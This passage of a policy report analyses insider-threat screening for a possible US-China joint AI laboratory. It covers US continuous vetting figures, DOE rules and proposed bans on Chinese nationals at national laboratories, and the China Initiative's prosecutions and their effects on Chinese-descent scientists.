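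In the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for late 2025, DCSA estimates that it now finds problems an average of three years earlier in high-risk posts and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones. The system produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, a laboratory with 2,000 staff would have about 23 alerts to look into each quarter.

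Some of the gain in speed comes from not having to wait for the next scheduled check. Jones, in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a blog post for job seekers with clearances, cites an earlier schedule of reinvestigations every six years for top-secret posts. A problem that began at a random point in that cycle would go unchecked for three years on average. Finding it immediately saves that time, but does not mean that the new check finds anything the old one would have missed. Jones also notes that an actionable alert is not a finding of wrongdoing.

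In slides from DCSA (2021), 43% of 44,000 valid alerts from automated checks contained information that the agency did not already have, and most alerts concerned crime or money. These figures do not measure how many spies were detected, though financial alerts can still help because debt is one reason people sell secrets. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Security Clearance* (2022) notes that the automated checks do not flag foreign-born relatives or overseas connections, which come up only in the initial questionnaire. American databases would probably not show that an official had visited a Chinese researcher's parents, or that somebody had paid money into an account in Shanghai.

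The alerts also create a lot of work. Czyz reports that the number needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* shows that the backlog of alerts awaiting further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. Most alerts turn out to be minor. Jamison's *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a quarter, of which 92% were low risk and 2% high risk.

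Agencies still seem to find the system useful. In a survey for GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025), about 51% of agencies said the wider vetting reforms had improved their ability to manage risk when taking on staff. But the survey measures opinion, and agencies may not know about the insiders they missed. The council in charge of the reforms rated its own work on risk management "Poor" in its progress report for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, partly because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

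A joint laboratory would have to rely more on what it can observe itself, such as who opens which files and when. Here too, nearly all the people checked would be innocent, so if software wrongly flagged just 1% of them each month, a laboratory of 2,000 would have about 20 false alarms a month.

### Nationality as a screening test

Nationality is easy to check and hard to fake, but it is a weaker test in a joint laboratory than Nowrasteh's thirtyfold gap between Chinese-born and native-born residents might suggest. That ratio depends on comparing small groups with the whole country. If half of the laboratory's staff are Chinese, then about half of its innocent staff are Chinese too. Even if every agent were Chinese, nationality could only double the odds that a given person is an agent, whereas the polygraph in the worked example multiplied them by five.

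The table shows what several rules would do in a laboratory with 1,000 Chinese nationals, 1,000 Americans and 4 agents. The polygraph rates come from the Council's hypothetical example, and the other inputs are again illustrative.

| Whom the laboratory refuses | Agents refused | Innocent people refused | Innocent people per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who fails the sensitive polygraph | 3.2 | 319 | 100 |
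| Anyone who fails the strict polygraph | 0.8 | 8 | 10 |
| All Chinese nationals, if all 4 agents are Chinese | 4 | 996 | 249 |
| All Chinese nationals, if 3 agents are Chinese | 3 | 997 | 332 |
| Chinese nationals who fail the sensitive polygraph, if all 4 agents are Chinese | 3.2 | 159 | 50 |

Testing only Chinese nationals, as in the last row, halves the number of false alarms, but they all fall on Chinese staff. Many of China's known spies were born elsewhere, and Beijing would probably recruit a larger share from other countries if only Chinese nationals faced close checks.

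A congressional report described in The Washington Times (2025) counted nearly 2,000 Chinese nationals working as researchers and contractors at the Energy Department's laboratories. Even if 20 of them were agents, which nobody has shown, about 99% of the people excluded by a ban on Chinese nationals would be innocent.

Supporters of a bar can reply that comparing the number of agents with the number of innocent researchers is the wrong approach, because one agent could do far more damage than one innocent researcher could do good. Let p be the probability that a person is an agent, L the loss that refusing an agent would prevent, and C the cost of wrongly refusing an innocent person. Refusal is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C. Suppose three of the 1,000 Chinese staff are agents and losing an innocent researcher costs $2 million. Refusing all the Chinese staff would then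 be worthwhile if keeping out each agent prevented a loss of more than about $665 million. The secrets of a leading AI laboratory could well be worth that much.

But the same calculation applies to the Americans. If one of the 1,000 Americans is an agent, refusing them all would be worthwhile if the loss exceeded about $2 billion. Nationality therefore changes the decision only when the loss falls between those two amounts. Above that range, the calculation favors refusing everyone, which would leave the laboratory with no staff. This suggests that the laboratory's real problem is how many people have access to its secrets.

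The argument also relies on the assumption that keeping out each agent prevents a separate loss. This is reasonable for plans and research methods, where each agent may know something different, but much less so for model weights, where one successful thief is enough. If a test catches 80% of agents and its errors are independent, the chance of catching all four is only about 41%. The laboratory would lose hundreds of innocent researchers and probably still have an agent on its staff.

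## How US national laboratories screen foreign nationals

The US Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories, and its rules for Chinese researchers vary by site. Three of the labs (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) work on nuclear weapons, and the law bars most Chinese citizens from them unless they hold a green card (permanent US residency). The others mostly do civilian research, and Chinese nationals can work there once an official has approved their access individually.

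### How many Chinese nationals have access

In June 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee wrote to the energy secretary to object to Chinese nationals being at the laboratories. Their letter cites the department's figures for fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2026). Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits, had 1,300 long research assignments and held 2,100 jobs. They also used the laboratories' user facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. A user facility is a large instrument or computer that outside researchers can apply to use.

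These figures add up to more than 10,000, but that is not the number of people. The last figure counts uses, so a physicist who ran three experiments may appear three times. Someone who visited for an interview and then got the job may appear as both a visitor and an employee. Older figures have the same problem. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) reports nearly 30,000 "trips" by Chinese, Iranian and Russian citizens between September 2021 and August 2024. It then breaks these down into 28,028 Chinese "nationals", 1,608 Russians and 304 Iranians, but the number of trips would equal the number of people only if each person came once.

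The senators also do not say how many of the 2,100 employees hold green cards. The department treats green-card holders as foreign nationals, so its figures probably include them. The number matters to the debate over a wider ban because the main bill in Congress would let green-card holders stay.

The department's rules required an American official to approve access for the thousands of Chinese nationals whom the letter describes as "infiltrating" the laboratories each year. The figures therefore measure how often the department approved access.

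### From request to approval

The Department of Energy sets out its screening rules in Order 142.3C, which it approved on 31 March 2026 to replace a version from 2021. One official copy has "423.1C" at the top of some pages, apparently a misprint.

Order 142.3C seems to have survived a large overhaul of the Department of Energy's rules in August 2026. The department's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) presents the reform as a way to remove "unnecessary barriers" for scientists, and ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) puts the number of revised or cancelled directives at about 58. Guidance that Berkeley Lab, a civilian laboratory in California, updated on 21 August still cites the order. The contract for Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, also lists it, alongside other orders that changed on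 18 August.

Suppose the Chinese researcher from the earlier examples is a postdoc on a visa and wants to work at a civilian laboratory. The laboratory files a request in the department's central database. It has to specify what information she would access, where, why and on what dates, and which department programme her work would advance. The same procedure covers remote access.

Because China is a country of risk, she has to complete a longer questionnaire than most foreign applicants. She must list ten years of work history without gaps, her education, recent PhD supervisors, publications and co-authors, and patents, and say who is paying for her stay. She must also state whether she has received money from the government of a country of risk in the past seven years, whether she has ever served in its military, intelligence or security services, and whether any immediate relatives work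 for that government.

The answers about military service and relatives depend largely on the applicant's honesty, and a planted agent would lie. The questions are still of some use because a laboratory that later discovers a deliberate lie can revoke her access without proving espionage. The question about relatives may also flag many innocent people, because the order doesn't specify whether a mother who teaches at a state school works for the government.

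The department's intelligence office then has other US agencies search their records for her name, which is called an **indices check**. For a Chinese national, this check must be complete before access begins, and it remains valid for two years. The order advises laboratories to file the request 45 days in advance. Jefferson Lab (2025), a nuclear physics laboratory in Virginia, told its staff in December 2025 that vetting for people from countries of risk would take 45 days instead of seven. Berkeley Lab now asks for 60 days and finds that reviews take almost that long.

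A clean result from the check is weak evidence about someone who has spent most of her life in China. In exceptional cases, an official can ask counterintelligence staff for advice instead of waiting for the check, unless the applicant is seeking a job.

The **Science and Technology Risk Matrix** is the department's list of emerging technologies that it wants to protect but that neither classification nor export rules cover. An unreleased method for training AI models could fall under it. If the researcher's project is in a restricted part of the matrix, the request ends unless the head of the department's local field office agrees to continue. The laboratory must then explain in writing how her access would benefit the United States. The intelligence office runs a deeper background check with other intelligence agencies, and an under secretary (one of the department's most senior officials)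 or someone the under secretary has chosen makes the decision.

The head of the field office usually decides whether to approve unrestricted work, but can delegate the decision to the laboratory's director. The director can pass it to another employee, who can't delegate it again. Counterintelligence officers advise on every request from a country of risk but do not have a veto. If the local official disagrees with them about the risk, the official can't simply ignore their warning; the dispute goes to someone more senior, and can go as high as an under secretary.

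Only US citizens can approve access or use the database. The Chinese government would be unlikely to accept either restriction in a laboratory it half owned.

### Hosts, supervisors and renewals

Approval for someone from China lasts at most two years. It can last up to four years for a researcher from a country the department does not consider sensitive, if her subject and workplace are not sensitive either. Berkeley Lab repeats the reviews every two years, and foreign employees must pass them to keep their jobs. Approval at Berkeley Lab does not give anyone access to another laboratory.

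Each foreign national has a host, an employee who is responsible for her conduct on the site. The host must understand her work well enough to know what she is doing, and must report anything suspicious. Hosting is probably one of the more useful parts of the system, because a colleague in the same field is more likely to notice odd requests for data than an agency that checks her name against records. Hosts need time to pay attention, so the order directs laboratories to limit how many people each one looks after.

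A Chinese national cannot host visitors from any country on the department's sensitive list. Jefferson Lab went further and told staff from countries of risk that they could no longer host any foreign nationals. Staff from these countries also may not directly supervise a contractor's employee who holds a security clearance, unless a senior official grants a two-year waiver. This rule makes it harder for a manager to press a subordinate for secrets, but it also limits a Chinese scientist's chances of promotion in a laboratory where many staff have clearances.

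The laboratory must reconsider a foreign national's access when it learns something new that bears on the risk. It has 30 days to continue, suspend or revoke her access. If it suspends her access, it has another 45 days to make a final decision. She must report a change of employment within 30 days. The order does not mention reporting a visit by officials to her parents, although that might be the most important thing to know.

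The department treats anyone who was born in a country of risk, or who works for an organisation based in one, as a national of that country. A Canadian born in Shanghai or a German employed by a Chinese university would face the same checks as a Chinese citizen. This makes it harder for China to avoid scrutiny by recruiting people with other passports.

But the order does not apply to US citizens, including those with a second nationality, so it would not have covered Wen Ho Lee, a naturalised American. The questionnaire, indices checks and two-year limit would stop applying to the researcher on the day she became a citizen. She would need a clearance to access classified information, but an American doing unclassified work might face little further vetting.

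### The bar at weapons sites

Congress wrote the bar on covered foreign nations into the defence act for fiscal 2025. Ambrose (2024) reported in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* that the Senate had also considered a similar restriction for all the department's laboratories, which was left out of the final bill. The narrower bar took effect on 15 April 2025. Congress re-enacted it in December 2025 in the fiscal 2026 defence act, and it is now in the U.S. Code under *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*.

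The statute forbids the department to admit citizens or agents of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea to non-public areas that directly support the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. The ban applies at the three weapons laboratories, at weapons factories, and at sites that support nuclear propulsion for the navy. The department can still admit these people to facilities with no direct connection to the NNSA's work. Some buildings house both NNSA work and other work, and Ambrose gives the example of the National Ignition Facility, which the department may divide into areas where the ban applies and areas where it does not.

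Order 142.3C describes the bar more broadly than the statute does, as covering "any facility" of the three weapons laboratories. A security officer who followed only the order might refuse someone the statute allows in.

The energy secretary can waive the bar for an individual, but has to certify four things to Congress at least 30 days before the person enters:

- Admitting the person is in the national security interest of the United States.
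- The person will see no classified or restricted data.
- The department has consulted other agencies about how to reduce the risk.
- The background check found no unreported links to the military or intelligence organisations of a covered foreign nation.

The order mentions only the first of these conditions, not the 30 days. It adds that someone with a waiver must still go through its ordinary checks.

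The two texts also differ on green card holders. The statute's bar does not limit the department's power to admit lawful permanent residents, so a Chinese citizen with a green card could work at Los Alamos. But under the order, access by "any citizen" of a covered foreign nation is "absolutely prohibited", with no exception for permanent residents.

The statute is probably the better guide. The order presents its prohibition as a summary of what Congress decided, and Ambrose reported in 2024 that the original version did not apply to permanent residents. The order's omission of that exemption therefore looks more like carelessness than a stricter policy. The statute allows the department to admit a green-card holder but does not require Los Alamos to employ her, so a job notice could lawfully set a stricter condition than Congress did. If Los Alamos did hire her, she would still be a foreign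 national under the order and undergo the same indices check as other Chinese citizens.

### One researcher, three applications

Suppose the postdoc, still on a visa, applies for three positions.

Her first application is to Los Alamos, for unclassified work in a building that supports the weapons programme. The bar still applies, so the laboratory could admit her only if it persuaded the energy secretary to certify to Congress that doing so served national security. Few managers would try this for a postdoc, so she would almost certainly be refused.

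She then applies to a civilian laboratory to work on a project in a restricted part of the risk matrix. No law bars her, but the field office can end the request by declining to pursue it. If the office proceeds, she needs the deeper background check and an under secretary's approval. This might take two months or more, and a company or university may hire her in the meantime.

Finally, she asks to run an experiment at a user facility on the same civilian site. Research under a standard user agreement is exempt from the matrix review, so a local official can approve her. She must still complete the questionnaire and wait for the indices check. Users from some other sensitive countries can begin before their checks finish, but users from countries of risk cannot.

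The results would change if she obtained a green card or became a citizen:

| Application | On a visa | With a green card | As a US citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related area at Los Alamos | Barred without a waiver | The statute allows admission, but the order's wording does not | No foreign-national screening |
| Restricted project at a civilian laboratory | Deeper vetting and high-level approval | The same | No foreign-national screening |
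| User facility at the same laboratory | Indices check and local approval | The same | No foreign-national screening |

The same researcher appears in every box, with the same parents in China. The department's answer depends partly on what she could learn at each site and partly on her legal status. It makes sense to give someone less access when the information is more valuable, because a leak would do more damage. The case for relying on legal status is weaker. A green card shows that she has built a life in the United States, and may give American officials more records to check, but an official in Beijing could still put pressure on her parents.

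The user-facility exemption is a reasonable compromise if outside users learn only about their own experiments. It would be riskier in an AI laboratory, where a supercomputer might hold the model weights and a user who could run the model might learn something about how the laboratory built it.

### Agreed projects and nuclear inspectors

Order 142.3C makes an exception for international projects. If a country has formally joined one under an agreement with the United States, its nationals can receive the project's information without going through the order's approval process. The order's examples include the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory. The exception applies only to information that the project produces and that the partners have agreed to share. Anyone entering the site must still follow its security procedures.

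The department can also approve a whole category of restricted work at once under an agreement between governments. An American-Chinese AI laboratory might use both provisions. The first would cover the results that the two governments had agreed to share, and the second could mean that an under secretary did not have to decide on each Chinese researcher separately. Neither would help if the laboratory were in an area where the statutory bar applied.

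Nuclear inspectors are closer to what a joint laboratory would need, because their purpose is to reassure other states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects some American nuclear sites under an agreement with the United States, and Order 142.3C exempts these inspections from its screening. The fiscal 2026 defence act also allows the department to admit anyone involved in such an inspection, whatever their nationality. The bar therefore does not in itself keep a Chinese inspector out of a weapons laboratory, though neither text gives the inspector a right to enter.

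Congress made an exception to one of its strictest rules so that international inspections could continue. That precedent applies only partly to researchers, because they spend years learning how the work is done, while an inspector checks particular things and leaves.

### The proposed ban at all 17 laboratories

In March 2025, Cotton and five Republican colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025), known as the GATE Act. Representative Pat Harrigan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' version, the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2026), in August 2026. The House version would bar all the national laboratories from admitting nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. It would also end the access of those already there on the day it became law. US citizens and green-card holders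 would be exempt.

The energy secretary could waive the ban after consulting the department's intelligence chief and a senior FBI official and certifying that the benefits to the United States outweighed the risks. Congress would be notified within 30 days after each waiver, whereas for the weapons sites it must be notified before the person enters.

The bill would change restricted projects less than it seems to, because Order 142.3C already requires a written account of how the United States benefits and a decision near the top of the department. It would make a much bigger difference to ordinary unclassified work and user facilities, where local officials can now give approval. The 1,300 long assignments and 2,100 jobs in fiscal 2025 would have required up to 3,400 waivers, depending on how many of those people held green cards. At ten per working day, the energy secretary would need more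 than a year to sign 3,400. Most researchers would probably never receive a waiver.

Supporters argue that the United States shouldn't help rival states close the technology gap. Harrigan told the Free Beacon that countries trying to steal American technology "should not have routine access to the facilities developing it". Cotton wants scientists from Russia and China "nowhere near our national laboratories". In their June letter, he and Lee also point to China's intelligence law, which they read as obliging every Chinese citizen to help the intelligence services on demand.

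Two arguments for a ban are stronger than the number of visits. The risk matrix covers only the technologies officials have listed, and they may recognise an important one too late. Screening also does little about people who pass every check and later take their knowledge home, as the scientists in the Strider study of Los Alamos did. A ban would prevent both kinds of loss, at least from people without green cards.

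The department opposed an earlier proposal for a similar ban in 2024. *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia* (Ambrose, 2024) quotes a spokesperson who predicted "a significant impact on our national laboratories". More than 8,000 of the roughly 40,000 foreign citizens with access in fiscal 2023 came from China or Russia, so a ban would have removed about a fifth of them, excluding any permanent residents. The Biden White House separately objected to the narrower bar at weapons sites, arguing that existing screening was designed to catch threats among visitors and that a bar would make it harder to talk to Chinese and Russian experts about preventing the spread of weapons. Congress passed the bar, but with exemptions for some of that work.

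The White House's first argument was weak, because a system designed to catch threats may still miss most of them. A more convincing argument for screening is that the laboratories do many kinds of work. Much of it will appear in journals, and the department gains little by keeping a Chinese physicist away from results that she will be able to read in six months. Individual approvals let it concentrate on the projects where a leak would matter. This works only if officials can identify those projects, and the two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether they can. Supporters of a ban do not trust the department to do so. Restrictions can also drive away good researchers, and the China Initiative provides better evidence of this than the access rules do.

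Another problem with Harrigan's draft is that it has no exemption for IAEA inspections. The existing statute's exemption applies only to the existing bar, so a Chinese inspector would apparently need a waiver under the new law, even at a civilian laboratory. The drafters may not have intended this, and Congress could fix it with one sentence.

PolicySoup's *GATE Act of 2025* (2025) lists the Senate bill as still in committee, and AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026) records no action on the House bill after its introduction on 13 August. Some House members are trying another route. According to ExecutiveGov, the House intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would deny intelligence funding to national laboratories that do not restrict access by nationals of certain countries. Cotton reported the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act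 for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), but its table of contents lists no section on access to the laboratories.

Congress is perhaps most likely to pass a wider ban through the annual defence bill, since it used that bill both to create the present bar and to re-enact it. The U.S. Senate's armed services committee sent the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) to the full Senate in June, but the two chambers had not agreed on a final text by mid-November. Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle it at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers. If the GATE Act does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

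### What the rules and access figures leave unknown

The access figures show how often Chinese nationals came to the laboratories, but not whether any of them took something they shouldn't have. A laboratory that hosted more Chinese researchers did not necessarily lose more. The senators asked the department how many Chinese nationals had access to export-controlled technology, and what assessments it had made of the laboratories where they were concentrated. It would be hard to judge the risk without those answers.

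These figures don't measure how much the screening prevents either. The department's database records whether each request ended in a completed visit, a cancellation, a refusal or a no-show, so the department could presumably publish the number of refusals. That number would be useful, but most of the people refused would probably be innocent, and it would leave out any agents who never applied because they expected to be refused.

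When the department extended the vetting period from seven days to 45, it could have compared how often the shorter and longer checks found serious information. If the longer check found nothing more, the extra wait would have had no benefit.

The effect of the statutory bar would be harder to measure. The bar would probably have kept out most of the postdocs and visitors in the Strider study who were Chinese citizens without green cards, but it would not have stopped Zhao Yusheng if he was a permanent resident or a US citizen. Researchers could compare the weapons laboratories with the civilian ones before and after April 2025, but few thefts are known, and they can take years to discover, so a comparison now would probably show little, whether or not the bar was working.

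## The China Initiative: prosecutions and effects on researchers

Access rules at the US national laboratories are preventive. From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Department of Justice also prosecuted people it suspected of helping China obtain American secrets and technology, under a programme called the China Initiative. Its best-known defendants were university professors accused of hiding links to Chinese institutions, the same links that vetting questionnaires cover.

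### Stolen secrets and undisclosed ties

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018. In *Criminalizing China*, Lewis quotes him as saying "Enough is enough" about Chinese economic espionage.

Some of the cases concerned stolen trade secrets. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes such theft a crime and sets a heavier penalty when it is intended to benefit a foreign government, which is called economic espionage. Prosecutors must prove that the information was secret, that its owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant knowingly took it.

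Other cases, which became known as research integrity cases, concerned undisclosed ties. Scientists who apply for federal grants have to tell the agency about their other jobs and funding. If a professor left out a post at a Chinese university, prosecutors could charge him with making a false statement, or with wire fraud if they thought he had obtained the grant by deception. They did not need to show that any knowledge had reached China.

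The Department of Justice (2021) claimed on its web page for the programme that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60% of trade secret cases had "at least some nexus to China". Both figures count accusations. Economic espionage is by definition theft for a foreign government, so the 80% figure measures how often prosecutors named China as the beneficiary, not how much theft there is.

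The FBI's director said in February 2020 that it had about a thousand investigations into China's attempted theft of American technology. By June he was citing more than 2,000 investigations that "link back to the Chinese government". Lewis calls this a marked increase, but the second description is broader, so some of the increase may come from the wording.

### What the case records show

The department never defined what made a case part of the Initiative, so reporters at MIT Technology Review built their own database. They described their method in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021). They began with the department's press releases, identified the people in them, and looked up their court records in PACER, the federal courts' online archive. The records did not always match the press releases. The reporters also added cases that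 officials had acknowledged as part of the Initiative but had left off the department's page, such as the case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

The database gave these totals in December 2021:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases | 77 |
| Cases with a charge under the Economic Espionage Act | 19 |
| Research integrity cases | 23 |
| People charged | 148 |
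| People of Chinese heritage | 130 |
| People who pleaded guilty or lost at trial | 40 |
| People still facing charges | 95 |
| People still facing charges whom the courts could not reach | 71 |

Only a quarter of the cases involved a charge of economic espionage or trade secret theft. Research integrity cases made up 30% of the total and about half of the new cases in 2020. Most of the other cases involved hacking, illegal exports, visa fraud or similar offences.

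Of the 53 Initiative defendants whose cases seem to have ended, 40 were convicted. That is about three-quarters, compared with the usual federal rate of about nine in ten. Many of the guilty pleas were to lesser charges than the original ones. Critics often cite a conviction rate of about a quarter, but that figure counts all defendants, including many who were still awaiting an outcome, often because they were abroad.

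Nearly nine in ten of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. This alone does not prove discrimination, because Chinese intelligence services may well focus on recruiting people of Chinese descent. To test for bias, we would need to know how many scientists of other backgrounds had hidden similar ties and what prosecutors did about them, but the Initiative was not designed to find researchers who hid income from countries other than China.

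The Committee of 100 (2021), an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, looked for bias in prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2020. According to MIT Technology Review, its study used court filings and press releases on all of these cases. The Committee estimated that as many as one in three Asian Americans accused of espionage might have been innocent. The estimate is based on the number of people who were never convicted of a serious crime. Some of them could still have been guilty, so the true share may be lower.

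### Four professors

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to stand trial under the Initiative. FBI agents watched him for almost two years without finding evidence of espionage. In February 2020, prosecutors charged him with hiding a post at Beijing University of Technology from NASA, which Congress has restricted from funding joint work with Chinese institutions. An FBI agent admitted at trial that he had used false information about Hu. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him, finding no evidence that he had meant to defraud NASA.

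Gang Chen, a naturalised American, had taught at MIT since 2001, according to The Wire China. Agents arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors charged him with failing to disclose connections with Chinese institutions when he applied for a grant. They dropped the case a year later, after Energy Department officials indicated that he had not been required to declare those connections. In AAJA Voices' *It won’t take long until it’s my turn*, Chen said the year had taken "a big toll on me and my family". He has since moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics.

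The case against Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, lasted almost five years. It began when a visiting scholar who had fallen out with Tao accused him of spying. Prosecutors indicted him in August 2019 for concealing a position at Fuzhou University, and in April 2022 a jury convicted him of three counts of wire fraud and one false statement. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions that September and later sentenced him to time served. In July 2024, a federal appeals court overturned the last conviction 2–1. The majority held that prosecutors had not shown that his false statement on a university form could have affected any agency's funding decision.

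Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, had joined the Thousand Talents Program, the Chinese state scheme that also recruited many of the scientists who returned to China from Los Alamos. Wuhan University of Technology had agreed to pay him up to $50,000 a month. He lied to federal investigators about these ties and left income off his tax returns. A jury convicted him of six felonies in December 2021. In April 2023, a judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement and a fine. The China Project's *TikTok is the focus of U.S. lawmakers* described the matter as "a case of economic espionage", but none of the six charges alleged espionage. In 2025, Lieber took a post at a Tsinghua University campus in Shenzhen.

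Lieber, the only one of the four not of Chinese descent, is also the only one whose conviction still stands. Four cases are too few to support a general rule, but in these cases ancestry would have been a very poor guide to who was concealing something.

### Why silence was easier to charge than theft

According to The Wire China, the government treated Chen's and Lieber's alleged failures to disclose as complicity in large-scale theft of American technology. Yet prosecutors charged neither man with theft, which would have been much harder to prove.

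Rowe (2023) explains in *Academic Economic Espionage?* that espionage cases are difficult partly because they usually depend on an owner who treats information as property and guards it, and universities mostly lack that culture. A professor's methods may appear in a journal within a year, and her students take them to their next jobs, so it is hard to convince a jury that taking them was theft of a secret.

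Hidden ties leave better evidence than transfers of research, because an investigator can compare a grant application with a Chinese employment contract without understanding the research or finding out where it went. Prosecutors still have to prove that the scientist meant to deceive and that the omission was material, meaning it could have influenced the agency's decision. The case against Hu failed on intent and the case against Tao on materiality. It was doubtful that Chen had omitted anything he had to declare.

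A researcher might not declare a tie because he is spying, wants to protect a second income, or misread a badly written form. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often people with undeclared ties and their colleagues pass on secrets, so we can't say how strong a warning sign an undeclared tie is.

Theft would be easier to prove at an AI laboratory than at a university. The laboratory would keep its model weights secret and record who opened them, so prosecutors could show that the information was protected and that someone had copied it. Theft of research methods that staff remember would still be almost as hard to prosecute at a laboratory as at a university.

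### The end of the Initiative and attempts to bring it back

Matthew Olsen, who became head of the Justice Department's national security division in late 2021, ended the Initiative on 23 February 2022 after a months-long review. He still considered China a significant threat but had decided that the programme was "not the right approach" (WFDD, 2022). He said that grouping the cases under China's name had helped to create a "harmful perception" that the department used a lower standard for cases linked to China or viewed people with family ties there differently (WorldECR, 2022).

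In his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) defended his colleagues and said he believed that genuine security concerns had motivated their work. He did not say that the perception was correct, but he did change how the department would handle cases against academics. His division would now supervise them and consider intent, materiality and the connection to national security before bringing charges. Where charges were not warranted, civil or administrative penalties might be enough.

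The replacement, the Strategy for Countering Nation-State Threats, covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ drops Trump-era ‘China Initiative’ but remains focused on nation-state threats*. Existing prosecutions went ahead, and Tao's trial began the following month. *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022), a client note from the law firm Skadden, called the Initiative's record "mixed".

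Defenders of tough enforcement reply that the threat was real, and they have good evidence. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, traces China's efforts to recruit scientists in America back to a 1950 letter asking them to return. It describes espionage as a significant part of the Thousand Talents Program. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) lists 152 publicly reported instances, excluding more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits and about 50 smuggling cases. Of the incidents whose purpose CSIS could identify, 48% were aimed at commercial technology and 38% at military technology.

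The Initiative also produced some strong theft cases. In November 2021, a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer in China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology. He had invited engineers who already worked for aviation companies to give talks in China. A judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Vetting before hiring tends to miss people like the engineers he targeted, who might be recruited after they start work.

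This evidence supports investigating theft, but is a much weaker justification for prosecuting professors over grant forms. In the CSIS survey, 45% of the identifiable actors were Chinese military or government employees, many of whom probably never worked for the organisation they stole from. Another 33% of cases involved non-Chinese actors, usually Americans recruited by Chinese officials. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, found "very little, if any evidence" that the programme had uncovered actual transfers of trade secrets. He is right about the four professors, but goes too far if he means to include Xu's case.

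Republicans in Congress have tried to bring the programme back. In September 2024, the House voted to create a similar "CCP (Chinese Communist Party) Initiative", but the bill did not pass the Senate. Since 2025, supporters have introduced a new version and tried to restore the Initiative through the Justice Department's annual budget. Neither attempt had succeeded by the start of 2026. A new programme could catch more people like Xu, but whether that would outweigh the harm depends partly on how the original Initiative affected the thousands of scientists who were never accused of anything.

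### Fear and departures

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at US universities. According to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford University centre that studies China's economy, 61% had considered leaving the United States and 45% were avoiding applying for federal grants.

The respondents were a convenience sample of people whom the researchers could reach and who chose to answer. Frightened scientists probably had more reason to reply, so the percentages may be too high for Chinese-descent scientists as a whole. The survey also had no comparison group, although some scientists of every background think about moving abroad, and most of those who think about it don't go.

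*Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a preprint by Xie and colleagues, tracks scientists' departures using the addresses listed in more than 2.3 million papers. A scientist whose address changes from Michigan to Shanghai, for example, has probably moved. Departures of Chinese-descent scientists rose by 75% after the Initiative began, according to SCCEI, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. But departures had already been rising steadily for years, so at least some of this increase would probably have happened anyway.

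### Lost output and funding

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, ran its own investigations alongside the Justice Department's. In August 2018, its director wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021, the disclosed cases involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases concerned China. Most of these investigations did not lead to court cases, but some scientists lost their grants or jobs as a result.

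Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied what happened to other life scientists. They compared 35,140 who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed after 2018. This method cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, but it assumes the groups would otherwise have followed similar paths.

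In PubMed, the main index of medical research, the number of papers by scientists with Chinese collaborators fell by only about 2% relative to the other group. Citations to all their papers fell by about 10%. Jia and colleagues cannot tell whether the scientists' work became less valuable or others became more reluctant to cite it.

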